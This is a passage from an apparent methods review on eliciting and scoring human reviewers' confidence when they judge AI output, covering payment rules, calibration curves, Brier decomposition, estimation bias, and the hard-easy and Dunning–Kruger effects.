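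Studies of AI help often ask people how confident they are before and after receiving it. Comparing the two numbers can mislead when people change their answer. Someone who is 70% sure of answer A, talks to a chatbot, and is then 70% sure of answer B has reported the same confidence twice, although the probability she gives to A has fallen from 70% to 30%. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* avoided this problem by tracking the probability each person gave to one fixed answer. After talking to the AI, people typically multiplied the odds they gave to its initial guess by about five. Those who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers multiplied them by only about three.

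A rise in confidence after help isn't necessarily a fault. In one version of their debate experiment, Carro and colleagues had each human judge deliberate with two AI judges after the debate. Among people who started with well-founded beliefs, average confidence rose from 66% before the debate to 79% after deliberation; among those who started with mistaken beliefs, it rose from 61% to 73%. Accuracy rose as well. By contrast, participants in the second *Confirmation bias* experiment became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

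### One rating for a whole session

The quickest design is to ask for confidence once, at the end. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied how well people detect deepfakes, which are videos faked or altered with AI. They showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them fake, and revealed the right answer after each verdict. Participants then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order, and only after that rated their overall confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers repeated this with a second set of videos. They collected 8,800 verdicts for each set but only 110 confidence ratings.

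Mean confidence was 77.6% for the first set, while accuracy over both rounds was 65.6%. For the second set, the figures were 76.7% and 63.8%. The group was clearly overconfident, but the size of the gap depends on which round people thought the question was about. Accuracy on the first set rose from 63.3% in the first round to 68.0% in the second, so the gap was about 14 points if they meant the first round and 10 if they meant the second.

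Hashmi and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether feedback changed people's confidence, whether people became suitably confident after correcting an error, or whether they were surer of repeated mistakes than of new ones. They also decline to conclude that more confident participants performed better, because confidence was correlated with accuracy for the first set of videos (r = 0.36) but not for the second (r = 0.09). Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown whether each person was surer of their right verdicts than of their wrong ones, because it would only have compared people with one another. Hashmi and colleagues recommend that future studies collect a confidence rating for every judgement.

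A question about a whole session is also harder to answer than it looks. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, an online guide for experimenters, notes that a belief about a frequency is an entire distribution. Someone who is independently 75% sure of each of 40 verdicts should expect to get 30 right, but the chance of exactly 30 is only about 14%. She could reasonably give the most likely number, the middle of the range or the average. Healy recommends asking about one randomly chosen case instead, which here would be "What is the chance that a randomly chosen verdict of yours is right?"

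### Why the payment rule matters

Researchers often pay people for good confidence reports, to encourage careful and honest answers. Some payment rules do the opposite. Let the outcome be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the reported confidence. A natural-looking rule is linear: it pays 1 minus the distance between r and the outcome. Someone who is truly 70% sure and says so expects

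0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she claims to be certain, she scores 1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, so her expected score is 0.70. Under the linear rule, she can therefore raise her expected score by exaggerating her confidence.

The quadratic rule awards 1 − (outcome − r)², which is 1 minus the Brier score for that verdict. A reviewer who is 70% sure now gets 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7, and still gets 0.70 by claiming certainty.

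| Report when the true belief is 70% | Linear rule, average pay | Quadratic rule, average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The same holds for any true belief p. Under the quadratic rule, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report r. It is zero when r = p and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so only an honest report maximizes the expected payment. A rule with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The linear rule lacks this property because its expected payment, (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, rises with r whenever p is above 50%.

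The proof assumes that people care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer to report 50%, which pays a certain 0.75, rather than take a gamble that pays either 0.91 or 0.51 and averages 0.79. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) addressed this with a rule under which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of raising the payment. Anyone who wants the prize should then do best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

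### Whether people respond as the theory predicts

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on beliefs the researchers already knew. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example three in ten, and then asked how likely the red urn was. Students only had to repeat the number to answer correctly, and doing so could help them win an $8 prize. The researchers told all participants that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning. They also showed one group exactly how each possible report would change that chance.

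This extra information made reports worse. People who saw the details gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. In the group with the details, more than half of these false reports lay between the truth and 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, which reanalysed the original data, confirmed this shift towards 50%.

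The formula for the quadratic rule helps to explain this. Reporting r when the true belief is p lowers the overall chance of winning by only (r − p)², so being 10 points off lowers it by one percentage point. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%. Losing 5 points in the likely case to gain 15 in the unlikely one can look attractive, even though her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Danz and colleagues also offered people the same pairs of chances without asking for any belief, and most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

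A pull towards the middle could hide the overconfidence that a study of reviewers is meant to measure. A reviewer who feels 90% sure and is right 80% of the time is overconfident, but she looks perfectly calibrated if the payment rule leads her to report 80%. Danz and colleagues found a comparable effect when they repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition. When participants weren't given the payment details, men rated their chance of winning a contest about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the difference was four points and not statistically significant.

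Payment might still help reviewers by encouraging effort, because they have to work out the right number, whereas the students already knew theirs. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took participants more time and effort and produced larger errors than asking without a reward.

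This evidence suggests that a researcher who pays participants for reporting their confidence should use a proper scoring rule, tell them truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance of a reward, and show the payoff table only to those who ask. In the group that Danz and colleagues treated this way, one person in 60 asked. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding the table and suggest coarser questions with simpler rewards, such as whether a belief is above or below some cutoff.

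### Bets and choices between verdicts

Having reviewers bet on their verdicts avoids asking them for a number, but the size of a bet reflects their attitude to risk as well as their confidence. If a reviewer bets £1 at even odds that her verdict is right, her expected gain is 2p − 1 pounds, where p is her probability of being right. This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so someone who cares only about average winnings should bet as much as possible whether she is 55% or 95% confident. People who dislike losing money will bet less.

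A better method compares the verdict with a lottery. The reviewer states her confidence, r, and a computer draws a random number, x, between 0% and 100%. When x is below r, she wins a prize if her verdict is right. Otherwise, she wins the same prize with probability x. Suppose she is 70% sure but says 90%, and the computer draws 80%. Her verdict gives her a 70% chance of the prize, when the lottery would have given her 80%. If she says 50% and the computer draws 60%, the lottery gives her a 60% chance, when her verdict would have given her 70%. She avoids both losses by stating her true confidence, whatever her attitude to risk.

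Inaccurate reports are penalized even less here than under the quadratic rule. The expected chance of winning is ½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2, so a report that is 10 points off lowers it by half a percentage point. This method is a form of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that it also made reports less accurate than unpaid ones, though it reduced accuracy less than the binarized rule did. The presentation seems to matter. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared a version in which people declare a number with a "clock" version, in which the lottery's chance of winning rises until they prefer the lottery to the bet. When enough participants were inexperienced, the clock version gave more accurate beliefs.

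Researchers can avoid asking for probabilities by having a reviewer judge two outputs and then choose which verdict to stand by. If only the chosen verdict can earn the prize, she should choose the one she thinks is more likely to be right. Reviewer A from the first section was surer of her right verdicts than her wrong ones. If she judged outputs in random pairs, stood by the verdict she was surer of and broke ties at random, about 83% of her chosen verdicts would be right, compared with 67% of the others. For Reviewer B, whose ratings carried no information about which verdicts were right, both figures would be 75%.

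A reviewer's general habit of giving high or low ratings can't affect this comparison, so the comparison can't measure calibration. It also yields less data, because 200 verdicts produce only 100 choices. With long pieces of code, the reviewer might have half forgotten the first by the time she finished the second.

### Letting judges abstain

Another option is to let people abstain. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelancers chose between two answers to questions about a story, with limited time to consult the text. Some questions came with written arguments for both answers. The freelancers moved a seven-point slider towards the answer they favoured, with three levels of confidence on each side, or left it in the middle to abstain.

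Under the first payment scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents. A slightly confident answer earned 30 cents if it was right and lost 5 if it was wrong. For a judge with probability p of being right, answering therefore earned more on average than abstaining when 30p − 5(1 − p) was more than 15, or when p was above about 57%. The most confident setting earned or lost 60 cents, and it became the best choice at about 67%. Parrish and colleagues, who worked out the payments at intervals of five percentage points, described these cutoffs as 60% and 70%. If judges follow the incentives, the payments give each point on the slider a meaning in probabilities, which an ordinary seven-point rating lacks.

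In Parrish and colleagues' early rounds, judges reported more confidence than expected. Several explained that they didn't like to seem indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than about 75% confident. They also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that frequent abstentions wouldn't disqualify them. Abstentions rose from 7–8% to 20–26%. Because the payments and instructions changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

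For first judgements made with arguments on screen, the change lowered the share of right answers by about 12 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by about seven. If the questions were equally hard before and after the change, judges would have been right on about 63% of the answers they now withheld. That is below the new cutoff, so abstaining was sensible. But this is only an estimate, because nobody can tell whether a particular withheld answer would have been right. A better design for measuring confidence would collect every answer first and then let the judge withdraw it.

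### Scoring the judges of debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for probabilities directly. The judges tried to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. In debates, two people or two copies of GPT-4 argued for opposite answers. In "consultancies", a single person or AI argued for one answer, which was right half the time. At each turn, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round.

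The judge's final score was log₂(P) − 0.05t, where P is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the quadratic rule. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1 either way. A judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and one who says 99% scores −6.64 if wrong.

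Judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, and these scores only determined their place on a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues asked judges to maximise their average score, which honest reports would do, but a judge who badly wanted first place might have gambled on extreme reports. Debaters could also see the judge's probabilities during the debate. Only the final probabilities counted towards the score, so judges could overstate or understate earlier ones to draw out better arguments.

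Misplaced certainty can lower a judge's score substantially. Judges in human consultancies were right 74% of the time. A judge with that record who always reported 74% would average about −0.83 before the penalty for rounds. The actual average was −1.24, of which the penalty explains only about 0.2. They would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges in every condition were also overconfident when they reported 90% or more, where the rule penalizes mistakes most. The scoring rule may still have made judges more careful, but there was no comparison group without it to test this.

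## Calibration and how to score it

A good payment rule encourages reviewers to report their confidence honestly, but an honest report can still be badly calibrated. A reviewer is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence s that she uses,

P(verdict is right | stated confidence is s) = s.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the same condition to computer models that output probabilities. The condition concerns long-run chances, so a researcher can only estimate from a test whether someone meets it. It also applies to one kind of output at a time, so a reviewer who is well calibrated on short factual answers may be badly calibrated on code.

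### Drawing and reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the share of verdicts that were right at each level of stated confidence (vertical axis) against that confidence (horizontal axis). With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence at that level, and a point above it means underconfidence. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) adds a bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability. This is useful because the curve alone doesn't show whether a point rests on five verdicts or 500.

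The three reviewers from the first section have different curves. Reviewer A's curve runs along the diagonal at 55% and 75%, then dips slightly below it at 95%. Reviewer B's is a flat line at 75%, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Reviewer C has a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

A curve's distance from the diagonal shows calibration, and its rise from left to right shows discrimination. A's curve rises by 35 percentage points, while B's doesn't rise. C always says 75%, so his curve is a single point and can't rise.

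### Turning the curve into numbers

Let N be the number of verdicts and a the reviewer's overall accuracy. At confidence level k, she states confidence s_k, gives n_k verdicts and is right on a share a_k of them. The simplest score is mean overconfidence, which is negative for an underconfident reviewer:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ n_k (s_k − a_k) = mean confidence − accuracy.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents that by ignoring the sign of each gap:

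ECE = (1/N) Σ n_k |s_k − a_k|.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the basis of the quadratic payment rule. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split it into three terms:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

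calibration term = (1/N) Σ n_k (s_k − a_k)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k (a_k − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a).

The split follows from the mean squared gap among the verdicts at one level, which is (s_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). The first part penalizes stating the wrong number, and the second is the variation that remains even if the number is right. For A's 80 verdicts at 95%, the sum is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925. Averaged over all levels, the first part is the calibration term. The second part averages to a(1 − a) minus the resolution, because sorting verdicts into levels with different accuracy reduces the variation within each level.

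| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overconfidence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1675 | 0.2155 | 0.1875 |

Mean overconfidence doesn't distinguish A from B, whereas ECE clearly does. But C has the best ECE, even though his confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to recheck. Selecting or paying reviewers by ECE would encourage them to work out their average accuracy and report it as their confidence every time. A has the best Brier score because her resolution outweighs her slight overconfidence.

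The uncertainty term also serves as a benchmark, since it is the score a reviewer would get by always reporting her average accuracy. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, treats a forecast as useful only if its Brier score is below this value, which requires the resolution to exceed the calibration term, and B does not meet this condition.

Resolution depends on how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, but not on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If A swapped her labels, saying 55% when she now says 95% and the reverse, her resolution would still be 0.021, but her calibration term would rise to 0.097 and her Brier score to 0.2635. AUROC2, the chance that a right verdict received more confidence than a wrong one, would show the reversal directly.

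### A calibrated reviewer who catches nothing

A reviewer who accepts every output unread when 5% are flawed catches none of the flaws, yet is right 95% of the time. If he reports 95% confidence in each verdict, he is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. His Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, far better than A's.

An early version of this problem arose in weather forecasting. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Tornadoes were so rare that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored higher.

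Reviewer E from the section on building tasks catches 60 of the 100 flaws among 2,000 outputs and is right 88.5% of the time. If she reports 88.5% confidence in every verdict, she is as perfectly calibrated as the man who reads nothing, but she would look worse because her Brier score is 0.102, more than twice his.

E is right in 97.7% of her 1,750 acceptances but in only 24% of her 250 rejections, because 190 of the rejections are false alarms. Her 88.5% confidence is therefore too low for acceptances and much too high for rejections, and the two errors cancel when an analyst pools the verdicts. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* warns that grouping predictions can conceal such opposite errors. Where flaws are rare, researchers should draw separate calibration curves for acceptances and rejections.

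Researchers can also score the probability that an output is flawed instead of the probability that the verdict is right. A reviewer who accepts an output with 95% confidence gives it a 5% chance of being flawed. The squared gap is the same either way, so the Brier score doesn't change, but the terms it breaks down into do. In weather forecasting, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, the uncertainty term doesn't depend on the forecasts. The same is true when the event is "this output is flawed", so the benchmark is 0.0475 for every reviewer. When the event is "my verdict was right", uncertainty depends on the reviewer's own accuracy, so the benchmark differs between reviewers.

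| | Accepts everything | E, 88.5% sure every time | E, with corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of a flaw, rejected outputs | no rejections | 88.5% | 24% |
| Stated chance of a flaw, accepted outputs | 5% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0594 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.1018 | 0.0423 |

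The man who accepts everything now has a resolution of zero, and E has a positive one. If E also learned how likely her rejected outputs were to be flawed, her Brier score would be 0.0423, which is better than his 0.0475. She might still sensibly reject an output with a 24% chance of a flaw if a missed flaw does enough harm. But the difference between their scores is small given that she catches 60 flaws and he catches none, so the Brier score should not replace the hit rate.

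### When chance looks like miscalibration

All these figures use the observed share of right verdicts in place of the reviewer's true rate, but in a short test the two can differ a lot. If a perfectly calibrated reviewer gives 20 verdicts at each of 55%, 75% and 95% confidence, her observed share of right verdicts will differ from her stated confidence by an average of 8.8, 7.6 and 3.6 percentage points respectively. Her ECE will therefore average about 0.07 by chance, although its true value is zero. With 80 verdicts at each level, the average falls to about 0.03.

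Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same upward bias in simulated computer models, and it was most severe for perfectly calibrated ones. This is because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so when the true gap is zero, every chance deviation adds to the score. When the true gap is 20 points, as it is for B at 95%, chance makes the observed gap too big about as often as too small, and the errors mostly average out.

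A perfectly calibrated reviewer with the same number of verdicts at each level would have an average ECE of about 0.036, so A's ECE of 0.02 is no evidence of miscalibration. The dip in her curve at 95% confidence is slightly more suspicious. She made eight errors in 80 verdicts, when the expected number was four, and a calibrated reviewer would make at least eight about one time in 20. B's ECE of 0.14 is much too high to be explained by chance.

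The bias also distorts comparisons between groups. If experts each give 400 verdicts and novices 40, the novices will tend to have a higher ECE even if both groups are equally well calibrated. A group that uses more levels of confidence will also tend to have a higher ECE, since each level then has fewer verdicts.

Random error in the ratings causes a different problem, which more data won't solve. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, tried to explain why one line of research found people underconfident and another found them overconfident. They reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error affects how people turn their true judgements into stated probabilities.

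For example, a reviewer might give 200 verdicts, half with a 90% chance of being right and half with a 60% chance. She can tell perfectly which are which, but when reporting her confidence she enters the wrong one of the two figures one time in five.

| | Rated 90% | Rated 60% | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 verdicts with a 90% chance of being right | 80 | 20 | 84% |
| 100 verdicts with a 60% chance of being right | 20 | 80 | 66% |
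| Expected share right | 84% | 66% | |

When the rater says 90%, she is right only 84% of the time, so an analyst who reads down the columns, as in a calibration curve, calls her overconfident. But verdicts with a 90% chance of being right get a mean rating of only 84%, so an analyst who reads along the rows calls her underconfident. Her mean overconfidence is zero because her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, but her ECE is 0.06 however many verdicts she gives. B could be an extreme case, someone who always feels 75% confident, as C does, but scatters his ratings at random.

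Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence in this way use the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. A manager who has to act on a rating of 90% can ignore this distinction and needs to know only that the rating means 84%. But a trainer needs to know the cause, because telling this reviewer to be less confident would make her feelings less accurate and leave the slips as they were.

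### Hard tests and easy tests

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977 and found that, on questions with two possible answers, overconfidence changed to underconfidence at around 75% correct. If the effect is psychological, a study that makes its planted errors harder to spot will make reviewers more overconfident. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of the effect comes from how researchers measure it.

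One cause is that ratings can't go past the ends of the scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can't report less than 50%, so any error in her ratings makes her look overconfident. Someone who is always right can't report more than 100%, so any error makes her look underconfident.

Another cause is that researchers use the same accuracy figure to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose several people each have a true accuracy of 75% and always report 75%. On a test of 20 items, one gets 17 right and another gets 13, purely by chance. The first appears to be underconfident by 10 points on an easy test, and the second overconfident by 10 points on a hard one. Neither is miscalibrated, but a plot of overconfidence against accuracy slopes steeply downward, because a lucky answer raises accuracy and lowers overconfidence by the same amount. Klayman and colleagues,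 whose method Juslin and colleagues borrowed, avoided this by measuring accuracy on one half of the items and overconfidence on the other.

There is also a regression effect. Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so when accuracy on a test is unusually low, confidence isn't equally low. Juslin and colleagues accept that part of this effect is genuine and would reappear if the study were repeated, but they doubt that it reflects a bias in how people process information.

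To see how much remained, they used 17 datasets from their own laboratory to calculate how steeply overconfidence falls as accuracy rises. A slope of −1 means each extra percentage point of accuracy comes with one point less overconfidence.

| | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for using accuracy twice | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
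| Both corrections | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

The final slope isn't significantly different from zero, but its interval extends to −0.47, so a moderate effect could remain. Juslin and colleagues urge caution because each correction rests on assumptions, and any mistakes could add up. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) concluded mathematically that judges of every type should show the effect in almost all circumstances. Finding it in a group of reviewers is therefore weak evidence of how they think.

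How experimenters choose their questions seems to matter more. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of general-knowledge questions that researchers had selected with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by nine points and about one point, respectively. Selected questions may include too many trick items, where a usually reliable rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Difficulty explained only part of the difference in overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and five for the random ones.

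Planted errors are selected items in this sense, especially if the experimenter keeps only those that an AI critic missed. Reviewers who are overconfident on them may still be reasonably calibrated on ordinary output. To check, a researcher could add a random sample of real outputs to the test, if experts can supply the right verdicts.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Comparing difficulty levels gets more confusing when "overconfidence" means different things in different studies. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings. Suppose a reviewer gets 30 of 40 verdicts right, the median among her colleagues. If she thinks she got 35, that is *overestimation*. If she thinks she beat most of her colleagues, that is *overplacement*. If she is 90% sure that her score is between 34 and 36, but people who give such ranges are right far less often than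 that, that is *overprecision*, or being too sure that a belief is accurate.

Confidence ratings for single verdicts can't separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of one's beliefs, because a reviewer who is too sure that a verdict is right does both. Moore and Healy recommend asking people about their performance over a set of items, where someone can be too certain without overestimating herself, for example by being too sure that she did badly. A calibration curve still requires ratings for single verdicts, so a study that measures calibration and also separates the two errors should include both kinds of question.

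Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any irrationality. People have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so they combine a rough impression, y, with what they expected beforehand, m:

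estimated score = αm + (1 − α)y.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for estimates of other people. Suppose a reviewer expected a typical score of 30 out of 40, but the test is easy and everybody scores 36. Even with an accurate impression of her own performance, she might reasonably estimate 33 for herself and 31 for her colleagues. She would then have underestimated her own score by three points and wrongly placed herself two points above the others. If everybody had scored 24 instead, the same reasoning would lead her to estimate 27 for herself and 29 for the others.

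An average gap between estimated and actual scores may reflect a test that was harder than reviewers expected. If so, telling them beforehand how difficult the test is should reduce the gap.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

The hard-easy effect appears when researchers compare tests. A similar pattern, the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, appears when they compare people, as those who perform badly tend to overestimate themselves most. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) treats the two effects as closely related, because a task that is easy for a skilled person is hard for an unskilled one. *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (PsyPost, 2023) reports that in Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter of students got an average of 10 out of 20 questions right and the highest-scoring quarter got 17, but both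 groups thought they had got about 14.

Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good performance as to produce one. If that holds for checking AI output, the reviewers who miss the most flaws will also be the least aware that they are missing them.

The plot alone can't establish this. If every student had a 70% chance on each of the 20 questions, knew it, and estimated 14, luck would still spread the scores. The bottom quarter would average between 11 and 12 and the top quarter between 16 and 17, while everyone estimated 14. This looks much like the original result, although these students have equal ability and perfect self-knowledge. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, offer a similar explanation that also takes into account that scores and estimates can't go beyond the ends of the scale.

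Real students do differ in ability, so luck in the scores can't be the whole explanation. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports a study that measured skill on a separate block of trials, so that a lucky score couldn't affect both the measure of skill and the measure of error. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and error was −0.43 for estimates of their own scores and −0.57 for estimates relative to others. But a further analysis attributed the pattern overwhelmingly to performance, and found that metacognitive factors either made no appreciable difference or worked weakly against it. Separate blocks don't remove every artefact, because noise still pulls the self-estimates towards the middle.

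There is also evidence for the original explanation. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's first studies and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues as findings that regression can't easily explain. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 participants and compared possible mechanisms. They showed that prior beliefs about one's own ability could produce the pattern alone, but their data favoured a model in which poor performers are also less sensitive to evidence about whether they answered correctly.

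The pattern is well established, but its cause is disputed. Researchers studying oversight can avoid much of the dispute by checking whether weaker reviewers are more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones, as long as they allow for those reviewers' lower accuracy.

AI help may change the Dunning–Kruger pattern. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in law-school admission tests. In the first, people with AI help scored about three points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about four. The usual difference in self-assessment between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared. Researchers who looked only for a Dunning–Kruger slope could therefore draw a favorable conclusion about a group in which nearly everyone was overconfident.

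### Better estimates from limited data

A researcher can put a 95% interval around a reviewer's mean overconfidence by resampling. This means drawing 200 verdicts at random from the reviewer's 200, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For both A and B it runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so 200 verdicts aren't enough to show that either is overconfident on average. In a study of many people, the researcher should resample whole reviewers, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

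Resampling works badly for ECE because every new sample adds chance error to a score that already contains some. A better method is to simulate a perfectly calibrated reviewer by keeping the stated ratings and letting each verdict be right with the stated probability. If the observed ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. Testing ECE against zero without this step is misleading. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw the simulated range as a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance.

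Reviewers who use a slider may rarely give the same figure twice, so the analyst has to group their ratings into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a reviewer is always right when she says 90%, and right 90% of the time when she says 100%. If both ratings fall equally often into one bin, her errors cancel out. Narrow bins inflate ECE because they contain few verdicts. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, produced drastically different curves with nine, 10 or 11 bins.

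Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Dimitriadis and colleagues similarly assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and they derive the bins from the data. Suppose a reviewer is right on 14 of 20 verdicts at 70% confidence, 12 of 20 at 80% and 18 of 20 at 90%. Accuracy falls between the first two levels, so the method merges them into one bin with 26 right out of 40, or 65%, and leaves the third unchanged. This removes spikes due to chance, but it would also flatten the curve of someone whose accuracy really did fall as their confidence rose.

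Another remedy subtracts the error that chance is likely to have added. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual calculation overestimates the calibration term and that no version of the decomposition can be completely unbiased. Their correction removes most of the problem:

corrected calibration term = calibration term − (1/N) Σ n_k a_k(1 − a_k)/(n_k − 1).

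This lowers the calibration term from 0.028 to 0.025 for B and from 0.001 to −0.0017 for A. A true calibration term can't be negative, so A's result means that her ratings are as close to perfect calibration as chance would allow. A researcher who averages over many reviewers should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

The correction does little for a single reviewer's score, which needs more verdicts to be accurate. Siegert simulated 100 tests of 250 forecasts each, in which the true calibration term was about 0.034. The usual estimate was too high by 0.003 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.001. But both varied from test to test with a standard deviation of about 0.012, four times the bias the correction was meant to remove.

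## Whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

Confidence ratings help in choosing which verdicts to recheck only if they separate right verdicts from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Reviewer A's ratings do this, but B's and C's do not.

### Four simple indices

The easiest index to explain is the *confidence gap*:

gap = mean confidence in right verdicts − mean confidence in wrong verdicts.

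Reviewer A gave 72 of her 150 right verdicts at 95% confidence, 45 at 75% and 33 at 55%, for a mean of 80.2%. She gave 8, 15 and 27 of her 50 wrong verdicts at the same levels, for a mean of 67.4%. The gap is 12.8 percentage points, or 0.128. Its weakness is that it grows when someone spreads their ratings more widely. The person in the earlier example who says 100% when right and 99% when wrong discriminates perfectly, but their gap is only 0.01.

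The correlation *phi* removes this problem. It is the ordinary correlation between confidence and being right, with right verdicts coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. If a is accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the confidence ratings, then

phi = gap × √(a(1 − a)) / s.

For A this is 0.128 × 0.433 / 0.166 = 0.33.

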